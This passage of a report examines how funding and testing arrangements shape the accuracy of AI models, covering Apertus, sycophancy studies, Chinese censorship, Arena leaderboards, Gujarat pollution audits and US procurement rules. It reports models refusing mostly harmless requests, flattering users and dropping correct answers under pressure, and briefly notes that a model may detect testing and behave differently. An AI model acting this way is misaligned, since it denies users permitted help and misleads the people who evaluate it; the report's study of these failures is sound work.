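Apertus also depends on commercial models for some of its example answers, including models from Alibaba, Moonshot and OpenAI. If those models learned to flatter during their own preference training, Apertus could learn to flatter from their answers. Xu and colleagues suspect that text written by other models caused a similar problem in Apertus 1.5, which sometimes says that another provider created it. They found no such claim in the data used for this part of its training.

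The Apertus team may soon have users' ratings as well. In September 2026 it announced that it would receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, to help improve Apertus, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). The feedback could reveal factual errors, but training directly on users' approval would recreate the incentive to please users, which advocates hope public funding will remove.

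### Accuracy beside commercial models

Xu and colleagues tested Apertus and other models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions, such as how much of the brain people use, that invite popular misconceptions. The table also gives results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. All the models tested are base models, which have learned from a large body of text but have not yet been trained as assistants.

| Base model | Developer | General knowledge (MMLU, %) | TruthfulQA (%) |
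|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 22B | European research group | 62.9 | 49.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Swiss public universities | 67.0 | 50.8 |
| K2-V2 70B | State-backed university in Abu Dhabi | 70.5 | 54.9 |
| OLMo 3 32B | Ai2, a nonprofit | 71.4 | 54.9 |
| Marin 32B | Open project led from Stanford | 71.6 | 53.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | Nvidia | 75.4 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Alibaba | 84.9 | 58.3 |

The two commercial models have the highest TruthfulQA scores, but they also have the highest general knowledge scores. Across the seven models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.93, and every model is within two points of the trend line. After adjusting for general knowledge, neither group does noticeably better on TruthfulQA than the other.

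The smaller models follow this pattern less closely. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.2% on TruthfulQA, below Apertus (49.0%), OLMo (46.9%) and Marin (53.7%), although its general knowledge was similar. This is mildly encouraging for public and nonprofit developers, but the comparison includes only one commercial model, from 2024. These are also base models, so their scores don't reflect later training, where a developer's goals should matter most.

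The finished Apertus models still guess often. On a set of short factual questions, the larger one answered 23.3% correctly, gave a false answer to 59.6% and declined 17.1%. It gave a false answer to 78% of the questions it did not get right. Artificial Analysis calculates its guessing rate in the same way but uses different questions, so the 78% cannot be compared with the 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

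The larger Apertus model improved at declining questions that mentioned things that do not exist, doing so 88% of the time, compared with 62% for its predecessor. But it may have become too cautious, because it also refused 67.6% of requests in a test of mostly harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, up from 2.9% before the later training stages. Xu and colleagues note that some of those requests deserved a refusal. A public developer that fears a scandal more than losing users may have particular reason to accept unnecessary refusals, though Xu and colleagues do not give that as the cause.

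The Swiss web agency Liip has compared Apertus with a commercial model in actual use. *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) describes two versions of ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that uses the City of Zurich's official web pages to answer questions. One runs on Apertus 1.5 and the other on GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. On 20 identical questions, Luna averaged 5.15 out of 6 and Apertus 4.70. Luna scored higher on six questions, Apertus scored higher on two, and they tied on 12.

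The difference may have little to do with the models themselves. Apertus costs Liip about four times as much as Luna for the same amount of text, so Liip gave it half as much source material per question. The two versions also used different software to find relevant pages. When someone asked for the mayor's name, Luna gave the right name and Apertus answered that it was not in its documents. Liip attributes this difference to the search software.

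The mayor question also shows a problem with the scoring. The previous version of Apertus gave an out-of-date name and scored 3, while the new version responded that it could not find the answer and scored only 2. Training a model to raise this score would teach it to guess.

### Sycophancy in nonprofit models

Nonprofit models can be very sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on two finished models from the nonprofit Ai2 and one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open AI models. In the first test, the researchers argued against the model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions. In the second, a user described their beliefs and asked the model to choose a side. The third measured how readily the model validated users and accepted their assumptions when giving advice.

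| Finished model | Developer | Dropped a correct answer | Agreed with the user's opinion | Sycophantic advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Ai2 | 67.9% | 93.5% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Ai2, from a Meta base model | 45.7% | 93.5% | 74.0% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Hugging Face | 42.6% | 91.7% | 74.5% |

On the first test, the two nonprofit models are 22 points apart, while Tülu 3 and the company's model differ by only three. The sample is too small to rank types of developer, but it shows that nonprofit status is not enough to prevent sycophancy.

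The researchers also tested each model after every stage of training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after an earlier stage, in which the models learned from example answers. In the advice test, for instance, OLMo 3's score rose from 52.9% to 83.9% during that stage.

This finding weakens one argument for public AI, because a developer who is free to ignore users' ratings will gain little if the flattery comes from the example answers. The finding does not clear commercial companies, since the study included none of the large closed models and OpenAI blamed the flattery in its GPT-4o update on a signal based on users' clicks. But it suggests that a public team would need to choose its example answers carefully as well as resist chasing approval.

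In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 open models from 10 families, including Apertus, through training. They gave each model a moral verdict as if it were the model's own, then had a user disagree. In the first version of the smaller Apertus model, disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict by 10 percentage points before training on example answers, 27 points afterwards and 30 points in the finished model. For OLMo 3 7B, the increase was already 54 points in the base model, before this training.

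Models with similar average scores can change their answers on different questions when users disagree. In one example, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When the user disagreed with the verdict, the chance that Hermes 3, a start-up's model, would change it rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's assistant, built on the same base model, it rose only from 49% to 60%. A short test could therefore rank two developers differently depending on which questions it included.

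Differences in ability between models also make the comparison harder. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested 17 models, all from companies, and found that more capable models were less likely to reverse their position under pressure. Google's closed Gemini models reversed their position on 11% of topics, and its smaller, downloadable Gemma models on 30%. Google makes both, so a public model as weak as Gemma could look much more sycophantic than Gemini for reasons unrelated to funding.

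None of these studies compares the calibration of public and commercial assistants, so there is no good evidence on which are more overconfident.

### When the state shapes the answers

A government can influence a model's answers without owning the developer, as China does. Its 2023 rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whoever runs them. The rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that undermines state power or national unity. The article containing these requirements also requires providers to improve the accuracy of their output, so their legal duties can conflict.

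A technical standard issued in 2024 uses tests to measure compliance with the political duty. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a second set it is supposed to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, so a company cannot comply by refusing all political questions.

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions to measure the likely effects of political censorship (*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, 2026). DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3%. The Chinese models were also more likely to give short or inaccurate answers.

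Some of the gap could arise because Chinese text on the internet is censored before any model learns from it. But the Chinese models also refused more often in English, which suggests that developers had restricted them deliberately. Individual errors are harder to interpret. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. That might be censorship or an ordinary hallucination, and the only way to tell is to look for a pattern across many questions.

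DeepSeek and Baidu are private companies, so this is funder-driven distortion only in a broad sense. The state does not pay for their answers, but it can shut them down. Public ownership could make such pressure easier to apply, since a minister can replace a director without passing a law. Governments can also influence private developers more gently as customers, as the American purchasing rules on "truth-seeking" models try to do.

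Political slant could also spread from one country's companies to another country's public models. The Apertus team used Qwen models as judges, and Singapore built recent versions of SEA-LION on Qwen. If a Qwen judge gave lower scores to frank answers about Tiananmen Square, training could teach Apertus to avoid them without anyone in Switzerland intending it. There is no evidence that this has happened, and researchers could check by testing Apertus on Pan and Xu's questions.

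Open publication would make this kind of slant easier to trace, because a small amount of training data can change what a model says. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) added 2,000 correctly labelled examples to the training of a model that judged whether people or AI had written various texts. The model got better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries but fell below chance on chat messages, even though its internal representation of the texts changed little. Researchers can compare a model's internal state with its answers in this way only if they can download the model, and they can find which training stage caused a change only if the developer publishes the intermediate versions.

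Publication only helps if outsiders examine the material. In August 2026, AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) assessed the public summary of Apertus's training data. It gave the summary 87% for transparency but gave the section on general information only 48% for clarity. Apertus learned from trillions of words and word fragments, so even careful inspectors can read only a tiny sample.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

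OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

OpenAI's nonprofit still has formal control of the business, but the business can now pay unlimited profits to investors. This is close to the conversion that weakens Glaeser and Shleifer's case for trusting nonprofits. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware add some protection by requiring the directors to put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety and security. That requirement probably wouldn't cover a misleading answer about a pension.

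Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's stated purpose requires truthful answers. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic's is equally broad. Delaware law requires the directors of both companies to balance their company's purpose against other interests and to report to shareholders on progress toward it at least every two years.

Users cannot enforce that duty, because only shareholders can sue over the balance. Those shareholders need to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company such as Anthropic, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A user who loses money because of a false answer would have to rely on consumer protection or contract law, which apply to ordinary companies too.

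Both companies promise honesty in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic writes that Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone. These documents probably affect answers more than the companies' legal purposes do, because the companies use them in training. But management can rewrite them without asking shareholders or users, and the Apertus charter has no special legal force either.

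### How to make a fair comparison

Researchers could test the effect of funding directly by giving several teams the same base model and different paymasters:

1. Give every team the same base model, computing budget, starting data and deadline.
2. Assign the teams at random to a payer. Some earn more when users return and subscribe. Others depend on an official who decides whether to renew their grant, and a third group answers to an independent board with a mandate for accuracy.
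3. Have people who do not know which team built which system ask them all the same questions.
4. Score false statements, false confidence, sycophancy and omissions separately, using a list of essential facts drawn up in advance for the omissions.

The test questions should include subjects on which the payers want different things. If the official funding the public system is responsible for housing, the test should cover housing policy as well as medicine. If the public system did better than the commercial ones on medicine but worse on housing, that would fit the theory that funders distort a system's answers. If it did worse on both, its developers might be less skilled.

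The test also needs many questions. If one system gave false answers to 20% of questions and another to 25%, researchers would need to ask each system about 1,090 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Liip's test, with 20 questions, could detect only a very large difference.

Testing with more questions does not make up for having too few teams. With only one team for each type of funder, a difference might reflect one talented engineer. If five commercial and five public teams took part and the type of funder made no difference, the chance that all five public teams would beat all five commercial ones would be 1 in 252. With three of each, it would be 1 in 20.

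Researchers should test the systems in the form that people use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts through companies' chat websites and through their interfaces for software developers (APIs). A study that used only APIs could miss sycophancy added by a website's hidden instructions.

Such an experiment would still be artificial, because real funders apply pressure for years and a team that knows it is in a study may behave better. Comparing existing assistants built from the same base model would be cheaper, because it requires no new training. Meta, the nonprofit Ai2 and the start-up behind Hermes 3 have all turned the same Llama base model into an assistant. This comparison would be less controlled, however, because their budgets, data and release dates differ.

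If Apertus's developers start training it on feedback from Proton's users, researchers could also test the model for sycophancy just before and just after that training. Its funder, staff and base model would be the same in both tests, so a rise in sycophancy would show that users' approval can distort a public model too.

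## Who tests AI systems for accuracy and who pays the tester

Customers, regulators and donors have to measure accuracy to reward it. A developer that needs a certain score to win a customer can make its model more accurate or make the test easier to pass. Rewarding high scores therefore improves answers only to the extent that the developer cannot influence the test.

The simplest way for a developer to shape how accurate its model looks is to choose which test results to publish. If two equally good models take the same 20 tests, luck will decide which scores higher on each test, and each model will win about ten. Each developer can then publish a table of correct scores in which its own model wins every test.

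A developer can also train its model on the test questions. If a model can answer 70% of a 1,000-question test and then memorises the answers to 200 of the questions, its score rises to about 76%, though it is no better at answering other questions. This can happen by accident, because people copy test questions onto websites that developers later use as training text.

Depending on who runs a test and how that evaluator makes money, a developer may be able to pay the evaluator, or to test many versions privately and publish only the best score.

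### The testers and their income

Developers publish their own test results when they launch a model. Their staff can test unreleased versions and read the training records, so no outside tester has better access. But developers also decide what to test, and OpenAI launched its flattering GPT-4o update without testing it for sycophancy.

Other firms sell evaluations to developers. The best known is Arena, formerly LMArena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors to its free website type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena publishes a ranking based on the votes and sells more detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026 and that OpenAI,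 Anthropic and Google routinely cite its rankings when they launch models. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

Arena resembles a credit rating agency paid by the issuers it rates, because the companies it ranks are among its customers. When LMArena announced the paid service in *New Product*, it promised to evaluate every model by the same method, "with no preferential treatment". Arena also has less room to favour customers than a rating agency does, because visitors cast the votes. But it decides which models can enter, how often each one appears and which scores the public sees.

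Governments run tests too. France has its own voting site, Compar:IA. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) focus more on security risks, such as whether a model can help with cyberattacks, than on everyday accuracy. When they do test accuracy, their choice of subject can reflect their government's interests. In 2025 CAISI reported that models from China's DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often than American models did. A government has less reason to pay for a test of whether models repeat its own misleading claims.

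Nonprofit evaluators include METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks, and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Nonprofits can still have ties to developers. OpenAI paid for Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and received most of the problems and solutions. Epoch first disclosed the funding in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, but outsiders could not check this.

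| Tester | Who pays | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own staff | The developer | Everything, including unreleased versions |
| Firms that sell evaluations | Developers, other businesses and investors | Released models, and unreleased ones that developers submit |
| Public rankings based on votes | For Arena, its paid services and investors; for Compar:IA, the French state | Released models; Arena also accepts unreleased ones |
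| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Released models, and whatever else companies agree to show |
| Nonprofit evaluators | Mainly donors, sometimes developers | Released models, and whatever else companies agree to show |

Outside testers usually need a developer's consent to see an unreleased model. Even a tester that takes no money from developers can therefore have a reason to avoid embarrassing them, because a company may refuse it access next time.

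### What voters reward

Arena's votes measure which answers people prefer, and voters favor accuracy to some extent. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly various traits were associated with winning an Arena vote. Factual correctness scored 0.11, behind structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16) and just ahead of confident statements (0.10). Answers that acknowledged uncertainty or their own limitations tended to lose (−0.05). A developer that trained a model to win these votes would have a reason to make it sound more certain than the evidence supports.

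Voters also lean slightly towards answers that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used an AI grader to compare winning and losing answers in 12,759 Arena votes. The winner was more agreeable in 28% of cases and less agreeable in 20%. Much of this is harmless, since users are often right. But the gap widened from 9 to 23 percentage points when the user had made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship.

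The same study found almost no such preference in a dataset designed to study diverse values, with annotators from five countries. For invalid moral and personal claims, those annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. The reason is uncertain because the sites and instructions differ in several ways, but asking people to vote does not seem to make a preference for flattery unavoidable.

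Style still affects votes when the platform is publicly owned. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 127,000 votes on Compar:IA, where one of them works. An answer with noticeably more bold text than its rival (one standard deviation more) had 11% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for length, vocabulary and other features. Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

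Zilinskas and colleagues found no clear sign that the adjusted ranking agreed better with outside tests of ability than the unadjusted one. A longer answer may be padded or more complete, and a formula that penalises length penalises both. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings, so that readers can see which models' positions depend on presentation.

Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It sells human evaluations in competition with Arena, so it had a commercial reason to find fault, but its examples include a vote for a response that invented a detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. A voter could have caught the error only by checking the film.

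### Testing many private versions

In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 did very well on Arena, but it was not the version Meta had released to the public. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a custom model optimised for human preference.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena before the Llama 4 launch. Google had tested ten private models between January and March, and the researchers found no private models from academic laboratories. They argued that a few companies could try many versions and reveal only the best. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and submits its own models to Arena.

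To measure the advantage of submitting many entries, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of different performance. Arena is right that chance can easily produce a 17-point gap when each score has a margin of about 20 points either way. But a developer with enough entries can benefit from chance by using its highest score. If those margins are 95% ranges, the best of ten identical copies would score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points.

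The size of the advantage from testing several versions is disputed in practice. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

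New votes correct for luck, but not for a developer's choice of the version that voters like best. If one private version wins more votes than another because it flatters users more, it will keep that advantage after release. Arena thinks it is good that its tests help companies find their best models, but the tests can identify the most accurate model only where voters can recognise accuracy. Willison objected that Arena's first response ignored the unpublished scores, which would have helped the public judge how well each company was doing.

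Arena has since tightened its rules, but under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its score settles. Arena marks a released model's score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes.

Developers also receive conversations from these tests and can use them for training. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions. The added data brought little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to real votes.

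Cheating is a further risk. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used public Arena data to simulate several kinds of manipulation and found that combining them could raise a model by up to 45 places. The weakness comes from the way such sites turn votes into rankings, so a site run by an honest public body would be as vulnerable as one run by a company.

### The auditors of Gujarat

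The best evidence on how to pay a tester comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Since 1996, factories there with high potential to pollute have had to get an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollutants on three visits a year and sent a report to the state regulator.

The system had strict rules on paper. An audit firm could lose its licence for false reports and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid on average about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

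Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a new system, which changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
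2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

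Late in the second year, the researchers also rechecked factories under the old system. Their auditors had reported that 93% were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The rechecks found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, to about 5% of readings. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still put 39% of factories in the narrow band below the limit for particles, while rechecks put only 14% there.

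Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories that had not chosen them, where their income did not depend on the client. The improvement therefore did not come only from recruiting more honest auditors.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes support each other. For example, a factory could bribe an assigned auditor if there were no rechecks, and a lenient auditor would still attract clients without random assignment. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy pay began. This is some separate evidence that the pay had an effect, though something else could have changed at the same time.

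A report to the study's funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes a second experiment at some of the same factories. Raising government inspections from two to four a year produced more citations, but the preliminary results showed no statistically significant fall in pollution. More checking may achieve little if no penalty follows.

### The American plan to assign rating agencies

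The United States nearly used random assignment for credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave high ratings to many structured securities, which bundle loans such as mortgages and divide them into slices of different risk. The banks that created these securities could choose which agency to pay.

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to stop issuers from choosing their own rating agency. A new board, with investors in the majority, would have assigned an agency to give each structured security its first rating, and issuers would still have paid for it. The board could have assigned agencies at random or favoured those with better records.

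The amendment was dropped in negotiations with the House of Representatives. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first and gave it wide discretion over what to do next. The commission published its study in December 2012, held a public discussion in May 2013 and never set up the system.

Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors might mistake an official assignment for official approval. Paying for accuracy, as Gujarat did, is one answer to the first objection, but it would be harder to do with ratings. Engineers could recheck a chimney within weeks, while it may take years to learn whether a mortgage security was rated correctly.

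According to Duflo and colleagues, New York's attorney general had already agreed on a milder reform with the agencies in 2008, which required payment up front. An agency could no longer lose its whole fee by disappointing a client, but issuers still chose the agency. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

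### A similar scheme for AI

AI developers could fund a common pool of testers in a similar way. No country is known to have used the following procedure to test AI systems for accuracy, and its details are only illustrative.

1. **Collect a levy.** Each developer pays a fixed share of its revenue into a fund, whatever its results. A levy of 0.05% on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised $13.5 million, or $54 million over a year at that rate. A public model such as Apertus would pay little or nothing but take the same tests.
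2. **Assign the tester at random.** The fund pays a flat fee that covers careful work. The developer cannot refuse or dismiss the tester, and the tester cannot sell it other services for, say, two years.
3. **Hide the questions.** The tester uses new questions and asks them through ordinary customer accounts. It tests the version on sale and publishes every score, including the bad ones.
4. **Recheck.** A second tester, who has not seen the first results, repeats a random 20% of the tests with different questions on the same subjects. Testers whose scores hold up earn more.

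Random rechecks would catch a habitually lenient tester quite quickly. If a tester inflated the scores of ten models, there would be only an 11% chance that none of them was rechecked. But each test would need enough questions to distinguish leniency from luck. If a model is right 95% of the time and two honest testers each ask it 50 questions, their scores will differ by more than five points about a quarter of the time. With 500 questions each, that would happen less than once in a thousand tests.

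Keeping the questions hidden is hard because a company's model usually runs on the company's own computers, so the developer receives every question as soon as the tester asks it. The tester would have to mix its questions with ordinary traffic and never use them again. Secrecy also protects bad testers, because outsiders cannot spot a badly written question or a wrong answer key. Publishing the questions after each round would help outsiders find these errors, but the tester would then have to write new questions.

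The second testers should have no stake in the first testers' business. In Gujarat, colleges that never audited factories of that class did the rechecks. If the same few firms took turns testing and rechecking, each would have a reason to go easy on the others.

If a minister appointed the people who run the fund, it might avoid questions about the government's record, and a public model whose answers flattered the minister would keep its good score. Public broadcasters have the same problem. Staggered terms and a role for the opposition in appointments would help in both cases.

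### Where the comparison fails

Two engineers who measure the dust from a factory chimney at the same moment with the same equipment should get similar readings. Many questions that people ask AI systems have no agreed answer, so two testers can disagree without either being careless or corrupt. For example, one might mark an answer about the effects of a minimum wage as balanced and the other might mark it as misleading. Paying testers to agree would encourage them to guess each other's ratings, and so to favour conventional opinions.

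The fund could limit accuracy pay to questions with settled answers, such as the maximum dose of a medicine or the deadline for a tax return. It could also publish how often testers disagree on other questions. Some judgements may be less subjective than they look. In a study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, an AI grader judged whether a model had agreed inappropriately in 299 replies, and it matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of them. The labellers were three of the researchers, who discussed their disagreements first, so testers with different politics would probably agree less.

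AI models also change more easily than factories. If a developer updates a model between the first test and the recheck, the two scores might differ and both be correct. To prevent this, the developer would need to keep the tested version available for a few weeks. A model may even detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which Arena gave as a reason why fixed tests fail.

Gujarat's factories had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. An AI developer with a low accuracy score faces no comparable penalty unless large customers refuse to buy. The levy is also untested, because the researchers raised the money for Gujarat's central pool and the factories in the new system got their audits free. Companies that have to pay for tests they cannot control would probably lobby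 against them.

A test limited to settled questions would miss some of the most important slant in a model's answers, because funders often care most about disputed subjects. Testers can look for this slant without deciding who is right. They could ask a public model to assess its own government's housing policy and then a very similar policy in another country. If the answers mention the foreign policy's failures but omit the same failures at home, they mislead users by omission.

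## Procurement rules that reward accurate answers

Large buyers could give AI developers a financial reason to make their models more accurate. Since December 2025 the United States government has required the language models it buys to be truthful. Its rules rely mainly on documents and promises from sellers, so paying for measured accuracy would require additional contract terms.

### The American rule on truthful models

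In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Five months later, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal spending, turned the order into instructions for purchasing officials. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or memorandum M-26-04, sets out two principles for the language models that agencies buy.

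"Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means the model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers to favour an ideology. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

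The truth-seeking principle covers false statements and false confidence, but neither principle mentions flattery or omission. A model that praised an official's weak plan would arguably comply with both.

Vendors must supply four things to show that they comply:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a "model card" or similar document, which often summarises the model's training, known risks and test scores
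- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

For some uses, such as chatbots that serve the public, agencies can also demand information about the model's hidden standing instructions, its scores for honesty and accuracy, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. OMB advises them not to demand sensitive technical data such as the model's parameters.

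Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, which must include a way for their own staff to report violations. Each contract should make the main requirements a condition of payment, so that the agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The rule is looser for public developers. An agency that builds its own model must consider whether to apply the requirements, and OMB expects it to document how it trained and tested the model. However, the agency has no vendor to dismiss. OMB also exempts national security systems and models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to both.

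OMB sets no minimum accuracy score. An agency could buy a model that gets a third of its answers wrong if the vendor supplied the right documents and agreed to correct violations.

### How agencies have applied it

In May 2026, the Department of Energy added some of the missing detail in a letter to its purchasing staff, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The department told them to put minimum accuracy thresholds in contracts and to have each system's accuracy tested before anyone relies on it. Each contract sets its own thresholds.

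Under the department's standard clause, a contractor must correct repeated errors at no extra cost and give advance notice of changes likely to affect accuracy. It must also verify every year that the system still complies. If the contractor does not fix a violation by the deadline, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation or end the contract.

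These are real penalties, but the duty they enforce is weak. The contractor guarantees that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, which is a promise about effort. Unless the contract also sets a threshold, a contractor whose model is often wrong could argue that it has complied. The contractor also carries out the yearly check itself. For now the letter excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

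The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for many agencies, published its own clause in the autumn. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually. Contractors have seven days to report a change that makes the model materially less truthful. The government may run automated tests for truthfulness and other qualities, and may suspend the model at any time.

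The government can test the system as its staff use it, with the same settings (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). This matters because a separate demonstration version might behave differently. The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service (the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*), so a vendor could not use its standard terms to forbid such tests.

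The Pentagon issued templates for its own contracts in October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that each part of the department must comply with the White House's directives but can adapt the contract wording to the risk.

### The dispute over the American rules

Supporters of the policy say that violations have real consequences. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) found OMB's memorandum less political than the order behind it, and closer to how the government would treat any high-risk contract. A buyer who cared about calibration would also require a model to acknowledge uncertainty, as the policy does.

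Merve Hickok, whose organisation campaigns for stronger safeguards on AI, quotes Kratsios but doubts that the repercussions exist. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors evaluate their own models and that users' complaints usually reach only the vendor. The memorandum is somewhat stronger on complaints than this suggests, because agencies must also give their staff a way to report violations, but OMB does not require anyone to publish the reports.

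Hickok's main example is Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI. Her organisation and others complained to OMB that Grok had produced conspiracy theories and cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll. She writes that, as of March 2026, the administration was still expanding its use of Grok. xAI had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, and agencies need to amend existing contracts only where practicable or before extending them.

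She also argues that language models have no mechanism for determining whether something is true. A buyer can count a model's wrong answers without settling that question, just as it can score a weather forecast without understanding the software behind it.

Other critics worry that the government will use the rules to decide what counts as true. According to Axios, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that the executive order mainly targeted diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. The GSA's first draft named those programmes as examples of prohibited dogma. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that officials might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as prohibited ideology, because the draft gave no standard for telling them apart.

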